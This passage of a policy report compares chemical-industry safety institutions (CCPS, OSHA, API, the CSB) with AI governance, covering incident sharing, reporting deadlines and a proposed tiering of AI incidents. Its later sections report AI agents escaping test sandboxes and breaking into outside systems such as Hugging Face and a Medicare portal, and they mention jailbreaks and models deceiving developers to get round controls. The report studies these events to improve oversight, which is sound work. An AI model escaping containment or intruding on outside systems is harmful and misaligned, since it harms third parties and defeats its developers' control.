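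The Forum's reports would have little force under either memorandum. Advice to commission outside testing "where appropriate" gives an inspector almost nothing to check the developer's actions against.

### A refinery case

The Commission first ruled on the meaning of RAGAGEP in September 2018, more than 26 years after the standard took effect. The case involved a BP refinery in Ohio and was largely about pressure relief valves. Friction in the pipe between a vessel and its relief valve lowers the pressure at the valve. If the loss is too large, the valve can chatter, or open and close rapidly, and may break and release the vessel's contents.

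In its guidance on these valves, API advised that the pressure loss should not exceed 3% of the pressure at which the valve opens, but added that an engineering analysis might permit a higher figure. BP relied on that exception. Its valves were built to close again once the pressure fell 7% below the opening point, so BP reasoned that a valve would stay open if the loss did not exceed 7%. Six weeks after the inspection began, BP lowered its limit to 5%.

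OSHA argued that 3% was the only recognised practice. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission rejected the argument because the most relevant source was the API document the employer had relied on, which was written by an industry committee and allowed exceptions. OSHA objected that API had never explained how to do the engineering analysis, but the Commission answered that the text did not require any particular method.

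OSHA might have won if it had argued for a 5% limit. BP's own expert witness had advised the company in December 2008 to adopt 5%, because a 7% limit left no margin for error. The two commissioners in the majority acknowledged evidence that anything above 5% was not good practice, but they declined to decide the point because OSHA had argued only for 3%. The third commissioner, Cynthia Attwood, would have upheld the citations for several valves above 5%. Her opinion suggests that the industry's text left OSHA room to enforce, at least on these facts, and that OSHA lost partly because of the argument it chose.

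Other parts of the case also depended on exact wording. Reports from the 1990s had advised BP to "consider" reducing the risk to people in nine buildings that an explosion might damage. OSHA thought BP's response inadequate, but the Commission held that BP only had to consider reducing the risk, as the reports had advised. Consultants and company engineers who write recommendations can therefore determine how much a company is later legally required to do.

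OSHA had proposed a penalty of $2.87 million, but after the appeals the Commission upheld two linked violations and a single fine of $7,000. The violations concerned pipes that connected the refinery's firefighting water to its other water systems, so oil could contaminate the water or too little could be left for a fire. Published guidance helped the regulator here, because BP's own audit had recorded that the connections did not meet standards from API and the National Fire Protection Association. The Commission used the audit as evidence that BP's managers knew of the problem.

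CCPS appears in the decision only as the source of a definition. It influences enforcement mostly indirectly, and bodies that write detailed equipment standards, such as API, play a larger part. This matters when CCPS serves as the model for an AI body, because the Forum's reports are more like CCPS's management books than like a valve standard.

### A second route through the Clean Air Act

Congress created another route in 1990 by adding a general duty clause to the Clean Air Act. The clause requires anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards of a release, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences if a release happens. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the clause and advises companies that have cut their chemical stocks that the clause has no minimum quantity. The clause therefore covers sites that hold too little of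 a chemical for OSHA's standard to apply.

The clause does not mention industry guidance, but in its *Guidance for Implementation of the General Duty Clause* (2000), EPA expects owners to follow recognised industry standards and practices "at a minimum". EPA also claims authority to demand more where an industry standard is too weak to prevent accidents. The guidance lists CCPS first among the non-governmental bodies that publish on process safety. However, the guidance is advice to EPA's own staff, and a company could ask a court to read the clause differently.

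Congress modelled the duty on an older one in workplace safety law. EPA gives four conditions for applying that older duty: an employer has left a hazard in the workplace, the employer or its industry recognises the hazard, the hazard is likely to cause death or serious harm, and there is a feasible way to remove or reduce it. A CCPS book can help prove two of these by showing that the industry knew of the hazard and by describing a remedy that other plants already use.

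An equivalent duty on AI developers would give the Forum's reports more force than readers might expect from their cautious wording. For example, the Forum's admission that further training can sometimes undo a model's safety training contains no recommendation, but a regulator could use it to show that developers recognised the danger. But members would then think harder before publishing such admissions. No federal duty of this kind applies to frontier developers. In a survey of US law, the lawyer Jonathan Tam of Baker McKenzie describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and says that several proposals in Congress for mandatory rules have not become law.

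### References to industry practice in AI law

California has gone furthest among the American states whose laws are already in force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed the state's computation threshold. These developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

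This is essentially the same device as RAGAGEP, in that the legislature named a kind of practice and the industry supplies the content. The duty is weaker, though, because a chemical company must show that its valve meets good practice, whereas an AI developer must only describe its approach to good practice. For example, a developer that explained why it had set aside the Forum's advice on control groups could argue that it had complied with the clause. The developer's duty to comply with its own framework is firmer. Once a developer adopts a Forum method in its framework in definite terms, California could hold it to that method, much as OSHA holds a plant to the practice the plant selected.

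The phrase "industry consensus" names no organisation, so someone will have to decide whose practices count. The Forum is a good candidate because its members include most of the leading American developers. But six companies are a narrow base for a consensus, especially since SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members. Under OSHA's classification, the Forum's reports would count as non-consensus documents, and a developer relying on them would have to show that others had widely adopted the practices they describe. A method that all six members used and documented would be easier to defend than one that appeared only in a Forum report.

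New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish their safety policies. Rijo reports that the amended version signed in March 2026 uses California's thresholds for computation and revenue. The two laws will therefore apply to mostly the same companies, which have good reason to write one framework that satisfies both. That would favour shared guidance, since a developer could cite the same Forum method to officials in both states.

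The European Union gives industry practice a more formal role. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that models above its own computation threshold carry this risk. Until formal European standards exist, a developer may rely on an approved code of practice to show that it meets its duties. A developer that does not follow an approved code must show the European Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

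That arrangement resembles the 2015 reading of "should", under which following the recommended route is acceptable and a company that prefers another must justify it. The code published in July 2025 includes a safety and security chapter for models with systemic risk, whose signatories adopt a framework for assessing and managing those risks. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission and took comments from developers, academics and civil society groups, so industry could influence the text but did not control it.

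Forum reports could still matter in Europe by explaining in detail how to meet the code's requirements. The code can require a developer to run a sound evaluation, but somebody has to work out how many people a threat simulation needs or how to test two safeguards together. If the Forum settled such questions in a way others could check, developers could cite its method as the state of the art, and the Commission could ask why a developer had used a worse one.

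### What the government has to supply

A reference to good practice does little unless officials can tell good practice from bad. OSHA's experience shows how much work that takes. According to EHS Today's *Petroleum Refineries* (2018), the agency only began inspecting refineries systematically in 2007, fifteen years after its process safety standard took effect. A team of inspectors and industrial hygienists spent about three months at a BP refinery. The hearing on the resulting citations lasted 19 days, and the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission ruled more than eight years after OSHA issued them.

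The inspectors also needed support from engineers. Galassi told them to consult regional coordinators, technical support engineers or a specialist office at headquarters on difficult points. He warned that some inspectors had cited API's relief valve guidance against ammonia refrigeration plants, where it did not apply. Even at BP, OSHA took its figures for pressure loss entirely from the company's consultants, who were checking 1,800 valves in a $6 million project. An inspector has to be able to find such records, understand them and notice what they leave out.

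Rulings then clarify what the phrase means. Christopher Bacon, a lawyer who represented BP, told EHS Today that a practice does not become RAGAGEP simply because OSHA says it is. His client stood to benefit from that reading, but the Commission had put the burden of proof on the agency. Companies now know to record which practice they chose and why, and OSHA knows not to rest a case on a single number. SB 53 had no comparable body of decisions as of November 2026, when it had been in force for less than a year.

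The American government has little technical capacity in AI. The obvious place for it is the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which tests models by agreement with their developers. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026) that the centre had $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. BP's review of the valves at one refinery cost more than half the American centre's annual budget, though BP spread the expense over several years.

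The centre also had no permanent leader. The government had hired and dismissed one director within days in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared politics would influence the centre's findings. Others thought closeness to the president might bring it more attention and money.

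CAISSI could affect how the law is applied by publishing its scientists' view of which evaluation methods work, although it is not an inspectorate and more money would not give it power to cite anyone. A state attorney general could use that view to challenge a developer's choice of method, and a judge could weigh it against the developer's experts. Without it, the main account of good practice available to both may come from the companies. Private evaluators can fill only part of the gap because, as the Associated Press notes, developers can limit their access or stop using them.

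### Current rules, or rules written by the regulated?

The best argument for referring to industry guidance is that a regulator cannot rewrite its rules every time engineers learn something. OSHA adopted its flexible phrase partly because some of the codes in its proposal might already have been obsolete. API revised its valve guidance in 2015, and the Commission observed that good practice in 2009 was not necessarily good practice in 2018. A rule that copied the earlier guidance would have kept it in force after the revision. The argument is stronger for AI, where the Forum labels much of its advice preliminary.

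The process safety standard does not require a plant to bring existing equipment up to a stricter version of a guidance document unless the change is explicitly retroactive. The plant must only establish and document that the old equipment is safe. This makes sense for a steel vessel that may last for decades. An AI law that copied the rule would let a developer keep an outdated safeguard on a model already in public use, even after the Forum had reported a new way to defeat it. Software safeguards are usually far cheaper to replace than pressure vessels, so there is much less reason to exempt them.

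Against the argument from flexibility stands the worry about regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The oil industry's part in this history gives the worry some substance. API wrote the valve guidance and the exception to it, and BP chose to rely on the exception. API and two other trade associations sued OSHA over how to read such documents and won most of what they wanted. All three also filed briefs in the BP case as outside parties. None of this required bad faith, and each step was lawful, but the public had no comparable representative on most of these occasions. (A steelworkers' union did take part in the BP case for the refinery's employees.)

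The exception also had an engineering purpose. Witnesses for BP testified that shutting down a unit to correct a loss between 3% and 5% could be more dangerous than leaving it running, because equipment is least stable during shutdown and startup. Attwood, who sided with OSHA on several of the valves above 5%, accepted that 5% could be good practice for existing equipment.

Capture is therefore hard to detect from a rule's text alone, because it depends on whether anyone outside the industry can reject a bad practice. OSHA can do so under the RAGAGEP standard, which requires a practice to be good as well as generally accepted. Galassi recorded that OSHA had previously found particular provisions in published guidance not protective enough to qualify. EPA claims a similar power under the general duty clause. To use these powers, both agencies need engineers who can recognise an inadequate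 standard and defend that judgement against the industry's experts.

For AI in the United States, this makes capture the stronger worry for now. SB 53 refers to the industry's consensus, while the federal centre best placed to question that consensus is short of money and publishes nothing. Removing the reference would not help much, since officials would then have to write technical rules with the same lack of expertise. Legislators could instead require that a practice be demonstrably effective as well as widely accepted, and fund staff who can judge whether it is. The Forum could make their work easier by stating its firmest advice as requirements that an outsider can check, such as reporting how often two safeguards fail together, and using "where appropriate" only when its members do not yet know the answer.

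## How companies share information about incidents

Chemical companies share what they learn from accidents through a free monthly bulletin, a confidential database and a common method of counting accidents by severity. The Forum's March 2025 information-sharing agreement does not clearly cover accidents that its members cause, and in 2026 several such accidents became known in other ways.

### A free page for plant workers

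The *Process Safety Beacon* requires very little work from the companies whose experience it draws on. A committee writes it every month, and anyone can suggest a topic. According to CCPS's *Happy 20th Anniversary Beacon* (2021), the first issue came out in November 2001, after representatives of member companies saw a need for a tool for operators and maintenance staff. A supervisor can pin the page to a notice board or go through it at the start of a shift, and CCPS encourages people to copy it.

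CCPS acknowledges that each issue of its one-page bulletin focuses on a few causes of an accident that often had many more. That is enough to remind an operator to check a valve before opening it, but an engineer redesigning the valve needs the full investigation.

In 2021 CCPS emailed the *Beacon* to just over 30,000 subscribers. It estimates that the *Beacon* has a million readers, which would require each subscriber to pass it on to more than 30 other people on average. That could happen at a large plant, but CCPS does not explain how it made the estimate.

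### The members' incident database

In 1995 a group of companies asked CCPS for a database in which they could pool their accident records. Vaughan and Kelly explain in *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)* that serious accidents are rare at any single site, so many years may pass before its engineers can see a pattern. With pooled records, engineers can compare how often fires break out during start-up and during normal running. Sepeda later found, in *Lessons Learned from Process Incident Databases*, that about a third of the incidents in the database involved fires.

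A company that wants to contribute fills in a standard form. The original version had 13 required fields and four optional ones, covering details such as the equipment involved, the event that started the accident and the lessons learned. An administrator inside the company must approve the entry, according to CCPS's *Participation in PSID*. In the process Sepeda describes, a database manager working for CCPS then checks that the entry is clear and complete, and sends any questions back to the company. Other companies can search the entry only after this step.

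CCPS removes anything that might identify the company. The original form did not ask for the day, month or city, and it made the year and state optional. Once an entry had passed its checks, CCPS was to destroy all paper and electronic records of the company's identity, its address and the date, according to Vaughan and Kelly. Today's system removes the company's name and address when the entry arrives, unless the company arranges otherwise.

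Only employees of participating companies can see the results. Government bodies and regulators cannot take part, even if they are CCPS members. CCPS's *Project Scope* bars users from discussing the contents with anyone else without CCPS's written agreement. In the contract that participants sign, CCPS states that the project "could not exist" without strict confidentiality.

This secrecy makes the records less useful. Nobody can ask the company years later whether its repair worked. If the company left out the year, nobody can tell whether such accidents are becoming more common. Companies may also hold back incidents that might lead to lawsuits or are "otherwise sensitive", in Vaughan and Kelly's words. The most serious accidents are the most likely to lead to lawsuits, so the database probably contains too few of them.

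The CCPS incident database also seems to contain too few accidents. At first, 24 companies took part, and each had to submit between one and ten incidents a year, depending on its sales. CCPS now asks for at least one. It gives a total of just over 875 incidents as of 2025, or about 29 for each year since the project began. If half of CCPS's nearly 300 members had each submitted one incident a year, they would have reached that total in about six years. Exxon alone had nearly 10,000 incidents in its own system when Vaughan and Kelly wrote, although these included ordinary injuries that made people miss work.

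The joining fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle. CCPS members paid $6,000 to join the database when it began, while a formal investigation of one major accident could easily cost more than $20,000. Writing up an accident for competitors also takes an engineer's time and a lawyer's approval, and the company gains nothing from its own entry. CCPS seems to know that contributions are a weak point. It has asked the database's steering committee to create incentives for them, and the contract allows CCPS to close the database if it receives too few.

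### Counting accidents by severity

The shared accident statistics began with the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent US agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot fine or regulate companies. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the CSB concluded that the industry was mostly tracking everyday injuries instead of process safety. In 2007 it asked API and the steelworkers' union to write a standard for measuring process safety (CSB, *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2022). API's standard and CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) now sort events into the same four tiers.

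| Tier | What it covers | Examples | Use of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Events with serious consequences | A fire that costs the company $100,000 or more; an official evacuation of the neighbourhood | Comparison between companies; published industry totals |
| 2 | Events with lesser consequences | A fire that costs between $2,500 and $100,000 | Comparison between companies; published industry totals |
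| 3 | Near misses and other challenges to safety systems | A relief valve opens because the pressure is too high; a test finds a shutdown system that would not have worked | Mainly inside the company |
| 4 | How well the company manages safety | Results of audits and of surveys of staff | Mainly inside the company |

Tier 1 events also receive points for severity in five categories: harm to people, the cost of damage, the size of the release, disruption to the community and harm to the environment. An event can score 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each category, up to a maximum total of 135. A fire that kills one worker and does $2 million of damage scores 9 for the death and 3 for the damage, for a total of 12. Because each level is worth three times the one below it, a disaster still stands out in a company's record alongside a handful of small leaks.

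To compare companies of different sizes, analysts divide the number of events by the hours that employees and contractors worked, then multiply by 200,000, roughly the number of hours 100 full-time workers work in a year. Dividing by hours can change the apparent trend considerably. American refineries reported 85 Tier 1 events in 2020 and 96 in 2021, a rise of 13%. But people worked fewer hours in 2021, so the rate published by API rose by 26%, from 0.0612 to 0.0770.

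Participation in these statistics is much higher than in the database. API surveys non-members as well as members, and for 2024, 27 companies that run 94 refineries and 95% of the country's refining capacity sent it data. Members of the American Chemistry Council also report their Tier 1 events and severity scores every year, according to the council's *Process Safety*. Statistics are easier to supply than a written account of an accident. API's published tables also give only national totals, so readers cannot pick out a refinery with a poor record.

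Even with a high response rate, the survey may miss events, because companies classify their own accidents and API mentions no outside audit of the numbers in its summary. Rule changes can also lower the count. In 2021 API and CCPS moved outdoor releases of strong acids and bases from Tier 1 to Tier 2 because they tended to do less damage than releases of toxic or flammable material. CCPS warned that reported events might fall even if plants spilled just as much. But the Tier 1 rate barely changed between 2020 and 2024, and API attributes most year-to-year changes to chance.

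CCPS considers near misses too specific to each plant to compare across the industry. It has also found that when a company starts to take near misses seriously, the number of reports usually goes up at first, because staff begin to report things they used to ignore. A regulator that ranked plants by their number of near misses would therefore penalize the plants where staff report most honestly.

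The CSB wanted regulators, environmental groups and scientists to help draft the standard. API invited a wide range of people, but none from those groups joined the committee. In 2022, fifteen years after making its recommendation, the CSB closed it, accepting what API had done as an alternative to what it had asked for.

### What the Forum's members agreed to share

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories that the new agreement covers. Lawyers and technical experts from the member companies spent about a year working out its scope before the companies signed it. The companies had already tried a simpler approach by then. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew about them. It did the same with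 OpenAI's reports on people who misuse OpenAI's models.

Vulnerabilities are flaws that could undermine a model's safety, security or intended function, such as a new jailbreak or a way to corrupt the training data. Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or tamper with it. For example, a company might share the technical traces that a group of hackers leaves behind. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, autonomous action and help with weapons of mass destruction.

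The agreement also limits how a company may use the information it receives. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. A company that learns of a new jailbreak can use it to test and repair its own safeguards, or to plan its response to a similar attack. It cannot use a rival's findings simply to improve its products. The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its public accounts mention no penalty for misuse, and they summarise the agreement without giving its wording. CCPS, by contrast, posts a blank copy of its database contract on its website.

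In February 2026 the Forum reported on the agreement's first year. Members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity, which are questions that either a researcher or an attacker might ask. It planned a trial with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers. But the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* does not give the number of items shared or companies that contributed, and it includes no example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it.

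Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", again without describing one. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a description of a working jailbreak would help attackers, but a count of shared incidents would not. CCPS keeps its accident reports just as confidential, yet it publishes the size of its database, which is enough to show that contributions are low. The Forum publishes no such figure, so outsiders can't check even roughly how much its members share.

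### Does the agreement cover a member's own accidents?

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, voluntary exchange in which everyone both gives and receives. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a particular kind of event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mostly by the developer's own staff.

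If a developer told its competitors about a worrying test result, and a law treated that conversation as proof that the developer knew of a reportable incident, its lawyers would soon tell its engineers to stop sharing such results. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants lawmakers to ensure that joining a sharing scheme does not trigger a duty to report. It also argues that near misses and early warning signs mostly belong in voluntary channels, because an authority that received every false alarm might overlook the serious cases.

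This would leave the voluntary channel as the main place for near misses, yet none of the Forum's three categories mentions them. Suppose an AI agent, a model that can use tools and carry out a series of actions with little supervision, gets out of its sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) during a test and enters another company's systems. This is not a threat in the Forum's sense, because that category covers attacks on models, not attacks by them. A badly configured sandbox is not obviously a vulnerability of the model either. The agent has shown a capability of concern, but its developer could tell the other members that the model can break into networks without mentioning that it has done so.

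A broad reading would include the accident, since a developer doesn't intend its model to attack an outsider during a test. Members could remove the ambiguity by adding a fourth category for accidents and near misses. CCPS has covered both in its database from the start, and it asks companies for the causes and the changes they made afterwards. Another AI developer would need these details to check its own tests for the same fault.

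The brief is less convincing on deadlines. The Forum warns that authorities will get unreliable reports if a deadline assumes the developer has already found the root cause. That is true, but an authority can ask for a short notice within days and a full analysis later. The Forum also recommends that companies with a duty to report help define what counts as an incident. These companies know which events their systems can detect, but they also have an interest in a narrow definition.

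### What happened in 2026

Several accidents in 2026 tested these arrangements. In June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, other OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI gave its account of the break-in in August in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems.

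| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|
| April onwards | Anthropic's models breach three organisations during wrongly configured tests | No public notice until 30 July |
| June | An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | Nobody; OpenAI does not yet know |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face tells the public about the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | OpenAI tells the public within days |
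| 30 July | | Anthropic tells the public about its three breaches |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare entry | |
| 26 August | | OpenAI, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research publish reports on the Hugging Face attack |
| 10 September | | OpenAI tells the Australian government about the Medicare entry |
| By 25 September | | OpenAI discloses that its agents had also probed US government websites |

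Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. In the Medicare case, roughly two months passed before OpenAI knew that anything had happened. Chemical plant operators can also miss a slow leak, but they usually notice a large release. An AI developer may have thousands of agents running and no one watching the one that goes wrong, and under any reporting rule it can report only the incidents it detects.

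No public evidence shows that the Forum played any part in these disclosures, but members could have exchanged warnings privately under the agreement. If Anthropic discovered any of its breaches before July, a confidential warning might have led OpenAI to check how well its own tests were sealed off. The Forum could remove some of the doubt by publishing how many warnings it passed on after each accident, and how quickly, while keeping their contents secret.

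Even a perfect exchange among the six members would have left out the victims, Hugging Face and the Australian government, because neither belongs to the Forum. CCPS's database has the same limitation, since other companies can learn from it but neighbours and regulators get no information. A legal duty to report matters far more to them than a sharing agreement.

### Deadlines in law

Governments have started to impose such duties on AI developers, and the deadlines range from one day to fifteen.

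| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after the developer discovers a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
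| The EU's code of practice, for developers that sign it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The European code addresses the Forum's concern about hasty analysis by having developers report in stages. A developer first reports what it knows, then sends updates until the problem is resolved, and has up to 60 days after that to send a final report.

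SB 53 covers four kinds of incident. The first is theft of a model, or tampering with it, that results in death or injury. The second is a developer's loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, a term the law reserves for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, unless the developer designed a test to provoke that behaviour.

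None of the 2026 breaches is known to have injured anyone, so California's law would have required a report only if the agents had deceived their developers in the way it describes. Whether they did is debatable. OpenAI or Anthropic may have reported anyway, but the law exempts these reports from public records requests. The European code fits better because it names cybersecurity breaches and does not require an injury. It is less clear how far the code applies to tests of a model that the developer has not yet released in Europe.

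OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare entry between 10 and 40 days after learning of it, depending on when in August it found out. It would have missed a 72-hour or five-day deadline whatever the date, and would have met California's 15-day deadline only if it found out on 26 August or later. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to report to the Australian government, which is now planning its own law.

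These reports also do little to warn other developers. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services is to publish a yearly summary of them with identifying details removed. A developer trying to find out whether its own tests share a reported fault could wait a year for only a sentence or two about it. A shared database could provide the details much sooner.

### What an AI incident database would need

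Developers would first have to agree on how to count incidents. CCPS has worked on such questions for years, and its metrics guide includes pages of worked examples. If several thickness measurements on one pressure vessel are too low, the plant records one event. If several companies share a site, the company that runs the unit where the trouble started records the event. AI needs similar rules. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. One database might list that as 700 incidents and another as one. To follow the chemical industry's practice, the developer running the agents would record one event for each affected organisation.

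The tiers could be adapted as well. The version below is for agents; harmful answers to users would need another.

| Tier | Possible definition for AI agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | An agent acts outside its developer's systems without permission and causes serious harm, for example by copying medical records or shutting down a public service |
| 2 | An agent enters an outside system without permission but does little or no damage |
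| 3 | An agent tries to leave its test environment and a safeguard stops it, or a check finds that the environment was open |
| 4 | The share of tests in which someone confirmed beforehand that the environment was sealed |

Under this scheme, the Medicare entry would belong in Tier 1 if the agent had copied patients' records and in Tier 2 if it had only looked around. Companies would disagree about many cases at first, as refineries did. API has said that most of the roughly 100 examples in its standard began as questions from people trying to use it.

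A count of incidents also means little without a measure of exposure. Suppose one developer has four breaches in 20 million hours of agent activity and another has two in 4 million. The first has more breaches but a lower rate, 0.2 per million hours compared with 0.5. Total hours are a crude measure because some agents, such as those with no internet connection, have little chance of breaching anything. The total should include only hours from agents with tools that could reach an outside system. Developers may regard even that figure as a trade secret, but they could give it to a neutral body that published only rates, or totals for the industry, as API does for refineries.

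Keeping contributing companies anonymous would be harder than it is in the chemical industry. When CCPS removes the name from an account of a refinery fire, the fire could have happened at any of dozens of companies. The Forum has six members, and their engineers could often guess whose model an account described. Admitting the many companies that build products on these models would make guessing harder and bring in more accident reports. Confidentiality makes sense for near misses, which companies could otherwise keep to themselves, but much less for a breach that has harmed an outsider, who has a right to know. Employees need protection too, because they may see an accident that their employer would prefer not to report. SB 53 already forbids developers from retaliating against certain staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risks.

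Finally, someone independent has to investigate the worst accidents. The chemical industry has common statistics because the CSB investigated Texas City and told the whole industry that it was measuring the wrong thing. A company's own report on one accident is unlikely to reach that kind of conclusion. METR and Redwood Research examined the July Hugging Face attack, but they have no legal power to make a developer cooperate with the next inquiry. Someone investigating an AI accident could read the agents' messages, whereas the CSB often has to work from wreckage. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and METR was able to study what they had written to one another. Such records last only as long as the developer keeps them, so an investigator would need the power to order the developer to preserve them as soon as an accident came to light.

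## How safety knowledge reaches engineers and students

A record of past accidents only helps engineers who know enough to consult it. CCPS tries to teach engineers what they need to know through university teaching material, short courses for people already at work and a professional certificate. In 2007, an explosion in Florida killed four people at a company whose owners had not recognised the danger of their process. The accident led to a change in what American chemical engineering degrees must cover.

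### Free teaching material for universities

In 1990 CCPS published a book of safety problems that professors could set as homework. Two years later it started the Safety and Chemical Engineering Education programme (SAChE) with 37 universities, according to *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025). At first SAChE supplied slides and quizzes for use in class, but few instructors used them. *SAChE Celebrates 30 Years of Advancing Safety Education* (AIChE, 2022) reports that by 2016 only a few hundred students a year were taking SAChE courses. Members of CCPS's advisory board complained that newly hired engineers knew too little about process safety and that most of their professors had never worked in industry.

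AIChE's charitable foundation then raised money from companies to turn the material into interactive online courses, free to students and professors. Chevron paid for the early work, and Dow was among the companies that supported the launch. Students had earned more than 216,000 SAChE certificates by January 2022, and CCPS (2025) put the total at over 360,000. Each certificate is for a single course, so the number of students is smaller.

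Companies also invite professors to free workshops at their plants, which show them how to work process safety into courses they already teach, such as thermodynamics, because few departments have room for a new course. More than 700 professors had attended by January 2022. Students can go to two-day boot camps, where engineers from industry set them practical problems. The boot camps reached about 1,000 students in the first five years or so, far fewer than the online courses reach. AIChE described five to seven boot camps a year in 2022, but CCPS held only three in 2025.

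### The explosion at T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories, a 12-person company in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive. Its owners, a chemist and a chemical engineer, had both worked in the chemical industry, but neither had experience with reactive processes, in which the main danger comes from the reaction itself. The following account comes from the CSB's investigation report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

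The chemist developed the recipe from old patents, which described the chemistry but generally not its hazards. He ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass vessel and reported that the temperature never went above 193°C. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with an organic compound and gave off heat. Above about 199°C, the sodium also began to react with the solvent, far more violently, but his reported temperatures were about six degrees too low to reveal this second reaction.

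The small glass vessel used in the laboratory needed no cooling, so it also didn't reveal that the production reactor would. T2's production reactor held 2,450 gallons, about 9,300 times as much. A vessel of the same shape with 9,300 times the volume has only about 440 times the surface area, so each patch of its wall must carry away about 21 times as much heat.

The first full-scale batch, in January 2004, became unexpectedly hot. The fifth ran away, meaning the reaction heated itself faster than the operators could cool it, and the tenth also overheated. T2 changed the recipe after each batch instead of stopping to find the cause. After the eleventh, the chemical engineer told investors that the plant was a success. In 2005 T2 made its batches a third larger, and the CSB found no record of a new safety analysis. A design consultant had earlier advised the owners to do a systematic hazard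 study, but the CSB found no evidence that they did.

The cooling system had no backup. It depended on one water supply and a set of valves that T2 repaired only when they broke. The last defence was a rupture disk, a plate that bursts at a set pressure to let gas escape. T2 had set it at 400 pounds per square inch and sized it for the hydrogen produced in normal operation. The CSB calculated that a setting of 75 would probably have released the pressure during the first reaction and prevented the second. Once the second reaction had started, a disk of any size set at 400 was unlikely to save the reactor.

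On 19 December 2007, during the 175th batch, the cooling failed. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague telephone the owners, who were off site. The chemical engineer drove back, warned an employee that he expected a fire and returned to the control room. At 1:33 pm the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed the engineer and three employees and injured 32 people, 28 of whom worked at neighbouring businesses.

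Regulation did not cover T2's process either. OSHA tested the mixture and found that its process safety standard did not apply to this step, so an inspector could not have used that standard to hold T2 to good practice. EPA's accident prevention rules did not list T2's chemicals. Guidance did exist in a CCPS book on reactive hazards, which was free online by the time the CSB reported, and in two sets of SAChE material on runaway reactions. But people who don't know that a hazard exists are unlikely to look up how to control it.

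The CSB concluded that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the hazard, and it linked this to the owners' education. The chemical engineer had a bachelor's degree in the field and sat on his university's curriculum advisory board, but few American degrees covered reactive hazards in any depth. Better teaching might not have been enough, because T2 was short of money, had bought a used reactor and had ignored a consultant's advice. Still, an engineer who had studied runaway reactions would have been much more likely to see the fifth batch as a reason to stop.

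### A new requirement for degrees

The CSB cannot order universities to teach anything, so it addressed its recommendations to AIChE and to the Accreditation Board for Engineering and Technology (ABET), which accredits American engineering degrees. AIChE proposes the criteria for chemical engineering degrees, and ABET approves them. CCPS therefore belongs to a society that can influence every accredited degree in that field.

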